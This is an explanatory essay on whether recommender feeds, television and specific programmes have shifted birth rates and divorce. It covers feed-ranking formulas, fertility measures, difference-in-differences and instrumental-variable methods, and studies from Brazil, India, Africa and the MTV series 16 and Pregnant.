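# Whether recommender systems can shift fertility and family formation

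## Recommender systems, birth rates and how causes are identified

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond. These systems produce the feeds of Facebook, X, TikTok and YouTube. Facebook alone ranks a personal feed for more than 2 billion people, according to its owner, Meta. Around the time these feeds spread, people in most rich countries began to have fewer children and marry less. Some economists now count smartphones and social media among the causes. Whether the ranking of content has had a separate effect is a narrower question that requires separate evidence.

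### How a feed ranks content

X (2026) has published code for its main feed, For You, along with a description of each step. When a user opens the app, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows. It also gathers posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, using a model that turns the user's history and every available post into lists of numbers, then fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. The system then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

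For each post that remains, a second model, adapted from the one behind X's chatbot Grok, estimates the probability of fifteen actions. The user might like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger over it or follow its author. The user might also mute the author or report the post. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

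Actions that signal dislike carry negative weights. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, then sorts the candidates by score and shows those at the top.

Facebook works similarly. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a page updated in June 2026, the system collects posts from friends, groups and pages, a lightweight model cuts them to about 500, and further models predict the user's responses and produce a score for each post. Meta says it uses over 100 prediction models. Most of those it lists predict clicks, comments, shares and viewing time, but some predict how a user would answer a survey question about whether a post was "worth your time".

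The probabilities are forecasts that can be right or wrong. The weights are a choice, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes as a judgment made by the platform. In the version of X's system released in 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, the figure for replies was down to 5.0. The invented example below applies each reply weight to two posts and keeps the 2023 weights for likes and reposts.

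| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photograph of a newborn | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.260 |
| A complaint about the cost of childcare | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.575 | 0.235 |

The new weight ranks the post about the baby above the complaint, reversing the old order. The company could have made this change without anyone there thinking about families.

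The recommender adds whatever the user does next to the history it uses for later predictions. Someone who lingers over wedding videos will tend to get more of them, whether they are planning a wedding, feeling envious or working in catering.

Neither births nor marriages are among X's fifteen actions or the predictions that Meta lists. Births would also be an awkward target for platforms, because a birth comes most of a year after anything on a screen that might have led to it, while a like comes within seconds. So if ranking changes births, it does so as a side effect, unless an owner or a government deliberately adds that aim.

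That statement covers only known objectives. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of X's code backwards from the finished feed. They found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list of labels or setting that X had not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. An outsider can check that the published objective does not include births, but cannot rule out an unpublished rule that promotes or demotes some kind of family content.

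### What birth rates measure

The general fertility rate is the number of live births in a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. In the United States it stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007 (Myers and Hooper, *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, 2026). It then fell by 22 percent, to 54 in 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reported a provisional figure of 53.1 for 2025.

A fertility rate is a better guide than a count of births, which can rise just because there are more women of childbearing age. This happened in the United States in 2024, when births rose by 1 percent while the general fertility rate fell by 1 percent, according to *Births*, the official report for that year by Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues. But the general fertility rate also depends on how many of the women between 15 and 44 are in their late twenties and how many are in their teens or early forties.

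The total fertility rate removes that dependence. It is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through today's birth rates at every age. Statisticians take the yearly births per 1,000 women in each five-year age group, from 10–14 up to 45–49, add them, and multiply by five, since a woman spends five years in each group. With the rates that Osterman and colleagues give for 2024, the sum is:

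(0.2 + 12.6 + 55.8 + 89.5 + 93.7 + 54.3 + 12.7 + 1.1) × 5 = 1,599.5

That is 1,599.5 births per 1,000 women, or 1.6 children each. A generation replaces itself at about 2.1.

The fall extends well beyond the United States. *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) compiles total fertility rates for the 38 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The median had been roughly stable for two decades before 2007, when it was 1.71. By 2023 it had fallen to 1.44. South Korea had the lowest rate, at 0.72, and Israel, at 2.85, was the only member still above replacement.

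The total fertility rate is the number of children a hypothetical woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates for every childbearing age. Completed fertility is the average number of children per woman that a generation has had by the end of its childbearing years. The two can differ for a long time because of postponement, which means having the same number of children later in life.

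Suppose a country has 500 women at every age and each has two children, which makes 1,000 births a year and a total fertility rate of 2.0. In year 1, couples put off 100 of that year's births until the next year. The number they put off rises by 100 each year until year 10, and from then on everyone has each child one year later than people used to.

| Year | Births due on the old timetable | Put off until next year | Arriving from the year before | Births that take place | Total fertility rate |
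|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 900 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 900 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

If women gradually shifted to having their children a year later over the course of ten years, the yearly birth rate would run a tenth below its old level during that time, even if every woman still had two children. A medium that only led people to start families later could produce this pattern, and researchers who followed births for only five years could not distinguish it from a lasting fall.

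American women appear to be postponing births. The mean age of mothers at first birth reached a record 27.6 in 2024. According to Myers and Hooper, birth rates between 2007 and 2024 fell by 70 percent at ages 15 to 19, 47 percent at 20 to 24 and only 7 percent at 30 to 34, and rose by 14 percent at 35 to 39. So far the later births make up for little of the loss. The rate rose by about 7 births a year per 1,000 women at 35 to 39, but fell by nearly 50 at 20 to 24. How far today's young women will catch up is unknown, because a woman who was 20 in 2024 will not turn 45 until 2049.

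### Four routes from media to births

One way media can affect family formation is by shaping people's idea of an ordinary family, which they learn partly from the families they watch. A soap opera about small, prosperous households, or a feed full of contented single thirty-year-olds, might change a viewer's idea of how many children to have, when to marry or whether to stay married. This could encourage or discourage marriage and childbearing, depending on which families appear.

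Information about contraception is a more direct route. A programme or video can explain where to get a contraceptive and how to use it, or it can put viewers off with stories about side effects. Any effect should appear mainly in unintended pregnancies, so teenage birth rates are a natural place to look for it. Myers and Hooper note that the American decline in births since 2007 has been sharpest in unintended births and at younger ages. An effect of contraceptive information would fit this pattern, but so would other explanations.

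Media use also takes time, some of which people would otherwise spend with each other. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate from a national time-use survey that Americans aged 15 to 24 socialised in person for 53 minutes a day in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024. Their games and computer leisure rose from 36 minutes to 67. The content hardly matters for this effect, because someone who spends the evening alone watching videos is unlikely to meet a partner, whether the videos are about chess or babies.

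The last route is the search for a partner. Of the heterosexual American couples who met between 1994 and 1998, 3.9 percent met online, and by 2017 the share was 39 percent. Online search widens the choice of partners, which could lead to more and better matches. It could also encourage people to keep looking, so the direction of its effect on family formation is unclear from theory alone.

How much each route could matter depends on how much of the fall in births comes from fewer people forming couples and how much from couples having fewer children. In the United States, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute 70 percent of the decline in children per adult aged 25 to 44 to a fall in the share who are married, and the rest to married people having fewer children. In Finland, according to research they cite, roughly three quarters of the fall in first births since 2010 was among people already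 living as couples, so a change in how people meet could explain much less of the decline there.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Simply comparing birth rates between users who see many baby videos and users who see few would be misleading. A woman who hopes to have a child next year probably spends more time on videos of babies, so the system shows her more of them. If she gives birth, her case will add to the correlation between baby videos and births even if the videos did not influence her.

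A randomised trial avoids the problem by randomly assigning what people see. Few trials are long and large enough to detect a change in births, so most researchers look for a natural experiment, in which chance, history or policy exposes some people and not others. They usually analyse these with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in exposed places with the change in unexposed ones. In the invented table below, only some counties get a mobile network.

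| Births per 1,000 women | Before the network | After the network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties that get the network | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Counties that do not | 75 | 71 | −4 |

Births fell by 8 in the connected counties and by 4 in the unconnected ones, which suggests that something other than the network was lowering births everywhere and accounts for 4 of the 8. The estimated effect of the network is the difference between the two changes, −8 − (−4) = −4. Comparing only the "after" figures, 62 and 71, would have given −9, but 5 of that 9-point gap existed before the network arrived.

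Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that exposed and unexposed places would have changed alike without the exposure. No one can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the two groups changed alike in earlier years. Until February 2011 the iPhone was available in the United States only to customers of the carrier AT&T, so Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T's network reached more than 90 percent of residents with 1,399 where it reached fewer than 10 percent. In the average covered county 66 percent of people lived in urban areas, compared with 28 percent in the others. Births in urban and rural areas may well follow different trends for reasons unrelated to the iPhone, so they gave extra weight to the uncovered counties that most resembled the covered ones. The method also assumes that exposure in one place doesn't affect births in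 the other, and a violation of this assumption is called interference.

Another method uses an instrumental variable, which changes exposure and affects the outcome only through that change. Hills make networks expensive to build, so Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used the ruggedness of each county's terrain to isolate differences in broadband and 4G coverage that were not caused by local demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rugged counties have 20 percentage points less coverage than flat ones and 2 more births per 1,000 women. Each 10 points of coverage would then lower births by 1 per 1,000 women. But rugged counties may also differ in jobs, religion or migration, any of which could change births independently of coverage and bias the estimate. Statistical controls can reduce this risk but cannot remove it.

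Researchers can also check a result with a placebo test, which reruns the analysis where no effect should exist. If an effect appears, the method is suspect. Myers and Hooper repeated their analysis with the coverage maps of Verizon and Sprint, which did not offer the iPhone until 2011, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that mobile coverage in general, or the kind of county that has it, explains their result. The test cannot rule out a cause specific to AT&T's territory.

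### Medium, content and ranking

Media could affect births in several ways, and even a flawless study measures only the effect that its comparison tests. A medium effect is the change caused by having television, the internet or a smartphone at all, whatever it shows. A content effect is the change caused by what the medium shows, with access held fixed, as when two towns have television but only one receives a drama about family planning. A ranking effect is the change caused by how a recommender selects and orders content, with access and the available content held fixed. The newborn post and the childcare complaint, for example, both exist under either weight, and only their order changes.

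A single route can involve more than one of these effects. Models of family life and information about contraception work through content, which a recommender can make more or less prominent. A system that predicts its users' tastes well may also keep them on the app for longer, so ranking as well as the medium could contribute to lost time.

Most studies of media and births measure medium effects, because the arrival of a television signal or a phone network leaves a dated, mapped record that researchers can compare with birth certificates. Changes in ranking seldom leave a record that outsiders can use, and a medium effect can't be used as an estimate of a ranking effect. An iPhone in 2008 gave its owner the web, email, maps and an app store, and ranked feeds were only one of its many uses. A fall in births where the phone arrived is the combined effect of all these uses, and ranking's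 contribution could be large, zero or even in the opposite direction. To isolate that contribution, someone would have to change the order of posts for a randomly chosen group of users, leave everyone else's feed unchanged, and wait at least nine months to compare births.

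## What happened to births and divorce when television arrived

Television reached different towns in different years, so researchers can compare births in places that already had a signal with births in places that didn't yet. In the best-known comparison, *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) tracked the spread of the Rede Globo network across Brazil and found that women living within reach of its signal had significantly fewer children.

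Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, though no government had a policy of lowering it. The country's military rulers cared more about populating remote borderlands than about family planning, and advertising contraceptives was illegal for a time. Over the same two decades, the share of households with a television rose from 8 percent to 81 percent. We can't tell from these national trends whether television contributed to the fall in births, because Brazil was changing in many other ways. Comparing towns that got the signal at different times is more informative.

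### How Globo spread across Brazil

Globo began broadcasting in 1965. The military government wanted television to help unify the country, chose Globo as its partner and subsidised credit for people buying sets. In a draft of *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) dated the network's spread using data from Globo on the location, range and opening year of each transmitter. They matched these data to 3,659 areas, each slightly larger than a municipality, whose borders stay the same from one census to the next. Only 4 of the areas had the signal in 1970, but 1,300 had it by 1980 and 3,147 by 1991.

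The comparison would mislead if Globo had gone first to places where births were about to fall anyway. Politics made this less likely, because the military regime used broadcasting licences to reward its allies, and the civilian government that followed did the same. In the late 1980s it gave many licences to companies linked to members of congress, who then voted to extend the government's term from four years to five. Such favours have no obvious connection with local birth trends. The spread was still far from random, since Globo first reached the most developed parts of Brazil, where women already had fewer children.

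To deal with this, La Ferrara and colleagues estimated an equation of the following form for each woman in each year:

chance of a birth = β × Globo + area + year + the woman's own characteristics

"Globo" is 1 if the signal had reached the woman's area by the previous year and 0 otherwise. The one-year lag allows for the length of a pregnancy. The area term removes every lasting difference between places, such as a local tradition of large families, and the year term removes changes common to the whole country. The woman's characteristics include her age, religion, marital status and number of children so far, and her household's schooling and wealth. β is therefore a difference-in-differences estimate of the signal's effect, with thousands of areas instead of two groups.

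The Brazilian census did not ask women when they gave birth, so the economists worked out the years from the ages of the children at home. A woman living with a two-year-old and a seven-year-old in 1991 must have given birth in 1989 and 1984. They counted only children under 12, who in Brazil very rarely live away from their mothers. As a check, they compared the number of children found this way with the number declared by women under 25, and the two matched in 96 percent of cases. A 5 percent sample of the 1991 census gave them 2.1 million observations, each covering one woman in one year.

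### The size of the effect

Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a post on an economics blog, quotes the main results of the published article. Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 percent of the average. An extra 1.6 years of schooling would have had a similar effect. By these estimates, the signal accounts for about 7 percent of the fall in Brazilian fertility. (News stories often give 0.6 points and two years of schooling, which come from earlier versions of the paper.)

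A reduction of 0.5 percentage points means 5 fewer births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 49. If a woman lived within reach of Globo's signal for all 35 of those years, and the effect was the same at every age, she would have 35 × 0.005 = 0.175 fewer children, or about one fewer for every six women. Brazil's average fell by nearly three children per woman in two decades.

The comparison with schooling makes the effect sound larger than it is. In the 2008 draft, an extra year of a woman's schooling lowered her yearly chance of a birth by only 0.3 percentage points, but this estimate holds household wealth constant, so it leaves out the part of schooling's effect that comes from making people richer.

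But these figures describe everyone within range of a transmitter, including people who had no television. The economists also ran a separate analysis of the 1970, 1980 and 1991 censuses, in which women aged 15 to 49 had 2.66 children on average and Globo coverage lowered that figure by 0.03. Over that period, about 41 percent of households owned a television. If only the women in those households watched, the whole effect came from them, which works out to about 0.07 fewer children per woman who watched. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because many people watched at a neighbour's house.

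The effect also varied with age. The figures below come from the draft, converted to births a year per 1,000 women.

| Age | Average birth rate | Change with Globo | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 99 | −2.4 (not statistically significant) | −2% |
| 25–34 | 135 | −9.3 | −7% |
| 35–44 | 57 | −7.3 | −13% |

This pattern suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. The overall decline in Brazil fits this. The average woman had one child by age 24 in both 1970 and 1991, but women in their early thirties had 4.4 children in 1970 and 3.2 in 1991. A woman of 40 who decides against a fifth child is unlikely to have it later, so the effect in Brazil was probably a fall in completed fertility, not just a delay in births. The American decline since 2007, by contrast, has been steepest among younger women.

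The effect on births was largest among less educated women. For women with no schooling, the draft's estimates imply 13.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women. Each year of schooling reduces the effect by 1.8 births, so it disappears at between seven and eight years. The economists argue that educated people could already read about other ways of living, or knew people with small families, while television was the main source of this information for everyone else.

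### Could something else explain the fall?

A town that gets a transmitter may also get electricity, a clinic or better jobs at about the same time. The economists allowed for several of these. Their measure of wealth includes electricity, piped water, refrigerators and cars, and their analysis across censuses also controls for the number of doctors and nurses. Because no set of controls is complete, they also looked at timing, using yearly birth rates reconstructed from four censuses. Birth rates did not decline in the ten years before Globo reached an area, then fell at once, and the fall lasted for the ten years they tracked. For roads or factories to explain this pattern, they would have had to arrive when Globo did in thousands of places. The speed of the fall is a little surprising, though, if the cause was a gradual change in people's idea of a normal family.

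They also ran placebo tests. Areas that did not yet have Globo but would get it by the next census should not yet have had fewer births, and the estimate for them was close to zero, at 0.002 more children per woman. But the margin of error runs from about 0.03 fewer children to 0.04 more, and the main estimate on the same measure is 0.03 fewer. The tests could therefore have missed a spurious effect as large as the reported one, which makes the yearly series better evidence.

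By the late 1980s most of Brazil had the signal, so, as happens late in any rollout, many of the comparisons were between areas that had just received it and areas that had had it for years. These comparisons work if the effect arrives quickly and then stays level. If the effect keeps growing, television is still lowering births in the areas that already had it, and the comparisons understate its effect in the new ones. The effect looks fairly level in the yearly series, which suggests the distortion was minor.

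### Soap operas, or just television?

So far this is evidence that television itself had an effect. La Ferrara and colleagues also examined whether the programmes mattered, particularly the *novelas*, evening soap operas that draw 60 to 80 million viewers. They coded the plots of 115 novelas that Globo showed at 7 and 8 pm between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters under 50, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. In Globo's first decade all but two of these novelas had a childless heroine.

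Nobody at Globo seems to have planned this as population policy. A novela usually follows four or five families, and giving each one six children would create too many characters to manage. Many of the writers also opposed the military government and liked to criticise traditional values. When a researcher asked Brazilian women to assemble pictures of television families and ordinary ones, they made the television families small, rich and happy, and gave the ordinary ones more children and unhappy faces.

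The economists looked for signs that viewers took something from these stories, and found one in children's names. They used school records from 366 areas for children born around 1994. In 33 percent of the areas with Globo, the twenty most popular names included that of a main character in one of that year's novelas, compared with 8.5 percent of the areas without it. Novela names tend to be unusual, so it is hard to see where else the parents would have got them. But only 47 areas lacked the signal, so the 8.5 percent represents just four areas. Choosing a name is also easy, and parents who name a daughter after a heroine have just had a baby. Their choice shows that they watch the programme, but not that it influenced how many children they had.

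A second comparison used a rival network, SBT, which started in 1980 and relied on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. If television as such lowered births, SBT should have lowered them too, but the economists found no significant effect. Most places that received SBT already had Globo, which weakens this result. In places without Globo, the draft estimates that SBT lowered births by 4 a year per 1,000 women, compared with 5.5 for Globo. The margin of error for SBT is wide, from 11 fewer births to 3 more, because very few places had SBT alone. The data are therefore consistent with SBT having either no effect or the same effect as Globo.

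The best evidence that the content of novelas mattered comes from changes in their stories. Globo coverage lowered births by 4.5 a year per 1,000 women overall, but by 7.5 per 1,000 among women within four years of the age of a leading character in the previous year's novelas. The effect was also about twice as large in years after a heroine had risen in society. A steady local trend cannot easily explain these results, because the heroines' ages and fortunes went up and down from year to year.

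Even so, the result on age may be flawed. Globo had little effect on women under 25 and a larger one on older women. If heroines were more often 30 than 18, the women who matched them in age would tend to be older, and would show a larger effect whether or not they identified with the heroines. The draft's table does not indicate that the calculation controlled for this. La Ferrara and colleagues call their evidence on content only suggestive, because their data cannot separate the effect of Globo's programmes from the effect of its arrival.

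### Divorce

Only 29 percent of the leading women in the sampled novelas were married, 12 percent were divorced or separated, and 26 percent were unfaithful to their partners. In *Television and Divorce*, Chong and La Ferrara (2009) used the same transmitter records and the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991, and found that the share of women who were separated or divorced rose significantly after Globo arrived. The increase was larger in small areas, where the signal reached more of the population, as one would expect if television was the cause.

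The effect was small. The online magazine MercatorNet reported a rise of "0.1 to 0.2 per cent" in the number of divorced or separated women aged 15 to 49. Chong and La Ferrara studied the share of women who were divorced or separated, so the rise was most likely 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, or one or two more women in every thousand.

The divorce study is more likely than the one on births to confuse television's effect with that of another change, because Brazil legalised divorce in 1977, between the first two censuses. The year term removes the law's average effect across the country, but if people in the richer areas that got Globo early were also quicker to use the law, some of that difference would look like an effect of television. A census is also a crude measure of break-ups because it counts only people who are separated on the day. A woman who left her husband in 1982 and remarried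 in 1985 appears as married in the 1991 figures.

The two Brazilian results are connected because separated women tend to have fewer children. The study of births compares women of the same marital status, so it leaves out any births that television prevented by breaking up couples. Television led to one or two extra separations per thousand women, so that omission can't have changed the total much.

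### Cable television in rural India

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) reported faster and broader changes in India. They used a survey of 2,700 rural households in 180 villages across Bihar, Haryana, Goa, Tamil Nadu and the Delhi area, visited every year from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages between the first and last visits. Jensen and Oster compared the same women before and after it arrived, and used the other villages to account for changes that were happening anyway. In the year that cable arrived, women became less likely to be pregnant, to want their next child to be a boy, or to say that a husband may beat his wife. They also gained more say in household decisions.

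Jensen and Oster thought the soap operas were responsible. The women in popular Indian serials lived in cities, had more education than village women, married later and often had professional jobs. But Jensen and Oster had no data on which programmes people watched, and cable also brought films, sport, news and advertising. The serials' message is also open to dispute. *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2014) points out that many Indian soap operas promote conservative and traditional values.

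Iversen and Palmer-Jones obtained the data and code from Jensen and Oster to repeat their analysis, and continued the work in *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018). Running the original code on the original files gave mostly the same results. They found problems when they examined how Jensen and Oster had built their measures and which women had changed.

The published article misreported a survey question on violence. Interviewers had asked whether a man may beat his wife if she misuses household money or spends it on herself, but the article said the question was about a wife whose family fails to provide the expected jewellery or money. About 80 percent of women in Tamil Nadu therefore appeared to accept beating for that reason, compared with 3.1 percent in a national survey. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones removed the question, the effect of cable on attitudes to violence shrank and was only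 marginally significant. They also found mistakes in the analysis of school enrolment. Neither correction directly affects the result on pregnancy.

Their finding that cable had no effect on women who had never been to school does matter for births. These women made up 53.8 percent of the sample. An earlier version of Jensen and Oster's paper mentioned larger effects among educated women, but the published article did not report that the effect on women without schooling was effectively zero.

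This is the reverse of the Brazilian pattern, in which women with no schooling responded most. Uneducated women in Indian villages may have had less control over what the household watched or how many children they had, and the prosperous city women on screen may have seemed too remote to imitate. But the Brazilian economists had a plausible reason for expecting the opposite, that television matters most to people who cannot read. If either result can be explained afterward, the theory that viewers copy the families they see does not yet predict which viewers will.

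The other explanation is chance. Iversen and Palmer-Jones judged that the survey had low statistical power, so it was unlikely to detect an effect of realistic size. Cable came to whole villages at a time, so the analysis rests on 21 villages, or about 315 households. A significant result is less convincing when it comes from a study with low power. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 are correct, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm for each wrong one.

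| Chance of detecting a real effect | Real effects found | False alarms | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 20 percent | 2 | 4.5 | 69% |

Studies with low statistical power produce as many false positives as stronger studies but detect fewer real effects, so a larger share of their significant results are false. Iversen and Palmer-Jones therefore warn that any significant result from the Indian survey may be a false positive. Because the sample is so small, an estimate near zero for uneducated women also does not rule out a modest effect on them.

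The households were also unusual, because the survey was about ageing and included only homes with someone aged 50 or over. The younger women in it lived with an older person, perhaps often a mother-in-law, who may well have had opinions about whether they should have children. Couples who lived on their own could have reacted to cable differently.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones found that the most striking changes in viewing habits were in households that did not own a television but were in villages with cable. These people presumably watched at their neighbours' houses, so television would have brought them company and conversation as well as soap operas. Talking with the neighbours may itself change a woman's opinions.

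### Television and births in Africa

La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, looked for the same pattern in surveys of women from 21 African countries. Women in homes with a television had 0.22 fewer children than other women of similar age, schooling and wealth. They were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be using contraception, an increase of about 15 percent. They were no less likely to want another child, but their husbands were less likely than other husbands to want more children than their wives did, so couples with a television seemed to agree more often about family size.

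This evidence doesn't establish television's effect, because families choose whether to buy a set. La Ferrara warns that those who buy one may differ from other families in ways the surveys don't measure. For instance, a couple who want few children have more money left for a television.

For Nigeria she therefore used signal strength, which people do not choose, instead of ownership. She calculated how well the national broadcaster's signal should reach each district, given the distance to its transmitters and any hills in the way. Where the signal was stronger by one standard deviation, a typical difference between districts, women were about 2 percentage points less likely to want another child. They also had fewer births, but the difference was not statistically significant.

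The Nigerian result only mildly supports the Brazilian one. It comes from a single survey in 2008, so there is no earlier data to compare it with. La Ferrara adjusted for region, altitude, latitude and longitude, but hilly districts may also have worse roads and fewer clinics, which could also affect births. Her two analyses are also inconsistent, because television reduced women's wish for another child in Nigeria but made no difference to it across the 21 countries.

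### What a rollout can and cannot separate

In all these studies, television could have lowered births because of what people saw or because of what they stopped doing in order to watch. La Ferrara sets this out in a simple model. A person has *T* hours and spends *h* of them on television. If an hour of other activities adds 1 unit to some outcome and an hour of television adds *m* units, the total is:

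Y = m × h + (T − h)

Without television, *h* is zero and the total is *T*. When television arrives, the total changes by (*m* − 1) × *h*. A rollout measures only this product, so it can't be used to find *m* on its own or to tell whether the change came from the programmes or from the hours they replaced. The invented figures below, in births a year per 1,000 women, show how different causes can lead to the same measurement.

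| What happens | Effect of the programmes | Effect of the lost time | Change in births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers copy the small families on screen | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Viewers ignore the families, but couples spend less time together | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| The programmes make viewers want children, but the lost time outweighs this | +3 | −8 | −5 |

Television may well have reduced births by taking up people's time. La Ferrara describes a study of Indonesia, which did not look at births, in which the economist Benjamin Olken found that villages receiving more television channels had fewer social groups and lower attendance at them. Religious groups did not decline, but others, such as savings clubs, did. In Brazil, fewer chances to meet a partner are unlikely to be the main reason births fell, because Globo had little effect at the ages when most people are looking for one. Married couples in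 their thirties could still have spent their evenings watching the novela instead of having sex.

Content can also change the direction of an effect. La Ferrara cites research in which Italian television encouraged Albanians to emigrate, and other research in which the spread of private channels discouraged Indonesians from emigrating. One possible reason is that Albanians had underestimated how good life abroad was, while Indonesians had overestimated it. So we can't use a finding that television lowered births in a country with large families, where soap operas showed small ones, to predict its effect in a country where most people already have one child or none.

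Unlike most experiments on individuals, rollouts last long enough for births to change and reach whole communities, so the estimate includes people who were influenced by their neighbours' viewing. If that influence spread to the comparison areas, it would lower births there too and hide part of the effect. La Ferrara and colleagues tested whether Globo's presence in a neighbouring area reduced births in areas without it. They found no reduction, and here the margin of error was narrow enough to exclude one of more than about 0.01 children per woman. The test would not detect changes that spread across all of Brazil at once, for example through national magazines or new laws, because the year term removes them.

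A television rollout cannot measure the effect of ranking programs for each viewer. Globo's schedulers chose the eight o'clock novela, and everyone in range of a transmitter could watch the same programs in the same order, whether they were newly married or had five children.

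## The dispute over whether MTV's 16 and Pregnant reduced teenage births

Globo's signal brought Brazilian towns a television network and its soap operas at the same time, so researchers could not tell which of the two lowered births. A new programme on a channel that people already receive is a better test of content. The best-known case is *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series that the American cable channel MTV launched on 11 June 2009. Each episode follows a teenager through the last months of pregnancy and the first months with her baby. Kearney and Levine (2014) estimated in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* that the series and its *Teen Mom* spin-offs reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent in 18 months. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018) reproduced that figure from the same data in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* and concluded that the show was probably not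 the cause.

The timing of the fall in teenage births made it plausible that the show had contributed. Between 1991 and 2008 the American teenage birth rate fell from 61.8 to 40.2 births a year per 1,000 girls aged 15 to 19, or about 2.5 percent a year. Over the next four years it fell by 7.5 percent a year, to 29.4. But the faster decline also coincided with a deep recession. Some commentators also thought the show glamorised teenage pregnancy by making its cast famous.

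### How Kearney and Levine estimated the effect

MTV broadcast the show nationwide at once, so no towns without it were available for comparison. Kearney and Levine instead compared places where many young people watched with places where few did. They counted the teenage births conceived in each of 205 local television markets during the 18 quarters before the launch and the 6 quarters after it. They measured viewing by the Nielsen rating, the percentage of people aged 12 to 24 who were watching.

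The show's own ratings could mislead, because girls may be more interested in a programme about teenage pregnancy where it is common or rising. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, MTV's rating in each market in the year before the launch. In the first step they predicted the show's rating from this earlier one. In the second they estimated an equation of this form:

log of teenage birth rate = β × predicted rating × after + market and season + quarter + unemployment + ethnic mix

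"After" is 1 for births conceived after the show started and 0 for those conceived before. The market and quarter terms work like the area and year terms in the Brazilian equation, and β is again a difference-in-differences estimate, this time with many levels of exposure.

Each extra rating point of earlier MTV viewing predicted 1.51 extra rating points for the show and was associated with a 3.58 percent fall in teenage births after the launch. Dividing 3.58 by 1.51 gives a fall of about 2.4 percent for each rating point the show gained. The show's total estimated effect was a 4.3 percent fall in teenage births, or 24 percent of the decline over those 18 months. An early version of *Media Influences on Social Outcomes* had estimated the effect at 5.7 percent, or about a third of the decline.

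If each rating point reduced births by 2.4 percent, a total reduction of 4.3 percent implies an average rating of about 1.8, meaning that 1.8 percent of young people were watching at a time. An audience that small is unlikely to have cut births by 4.3 percent on its own, so the effect must have come from a much larger group who watched occasionally, saw repeats or heard about the show from friends. This is possible, since MTV showed repeats all year. It is harder to explain why the estimated fall in births was no larger in the second nine months than in the first, even though ratings almost tripled in the first year.

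### An apparent effect before the show began

The method assumes parallel trends: without the show, teenage births would have changed by the same percentage in markets that watched a lot of MTV as in markets that watched little. Jaeger and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating the analysis with 11 false start dates between mid-2005 and early 2008, using only data from before the real launch. All 11 estimates showed a fall in births, and 9 were statistically significant at the lenient 10 percent level. With a false start date of January 2007, the show appeared to lower births by 2.2 percent per rating point, almost as much as with the real date.

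Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, objected that these tests use nearly the same data, so nine failures are much weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be. They ran their own placebo test, as if the show had started in January 2008, and found no significant effect. But the confidence interval runs from a 4.6 percent fall in births to a 2.0 percent rise per point of earlier MTV viewing, so the test could have missed a false effect as large as the 3.6 percent fall they reported for the real show.

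They also conceded that placebo tests fail for 2002 to 2007. They argued that births in markets where people watched more MTV fell steadily relative to other markets in those years, then dropped suddenly below that trend in 2009. Their own estimates give this some support, since a straight line fitted to the pre-show estimates and extended into 2010 accounts for only about a quarter of the later drop.

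Another way to separate a sudden drop from a drift is to give each market its own curved trend. *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?* (Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, 2016), an earlier critique by the same team, did this. The table gives its estimates of the change in teenage births per rating point.

| Years of data | Original method | With a curved trend for each market |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | −2.4% | −1.6% |
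| 2003–2011 | −3.1% | −1.7% |
| 2001–2012 | −3.7% | −0.8% (not statistically significant) |
| 1999–2013 | −3.6% | −1.4% |

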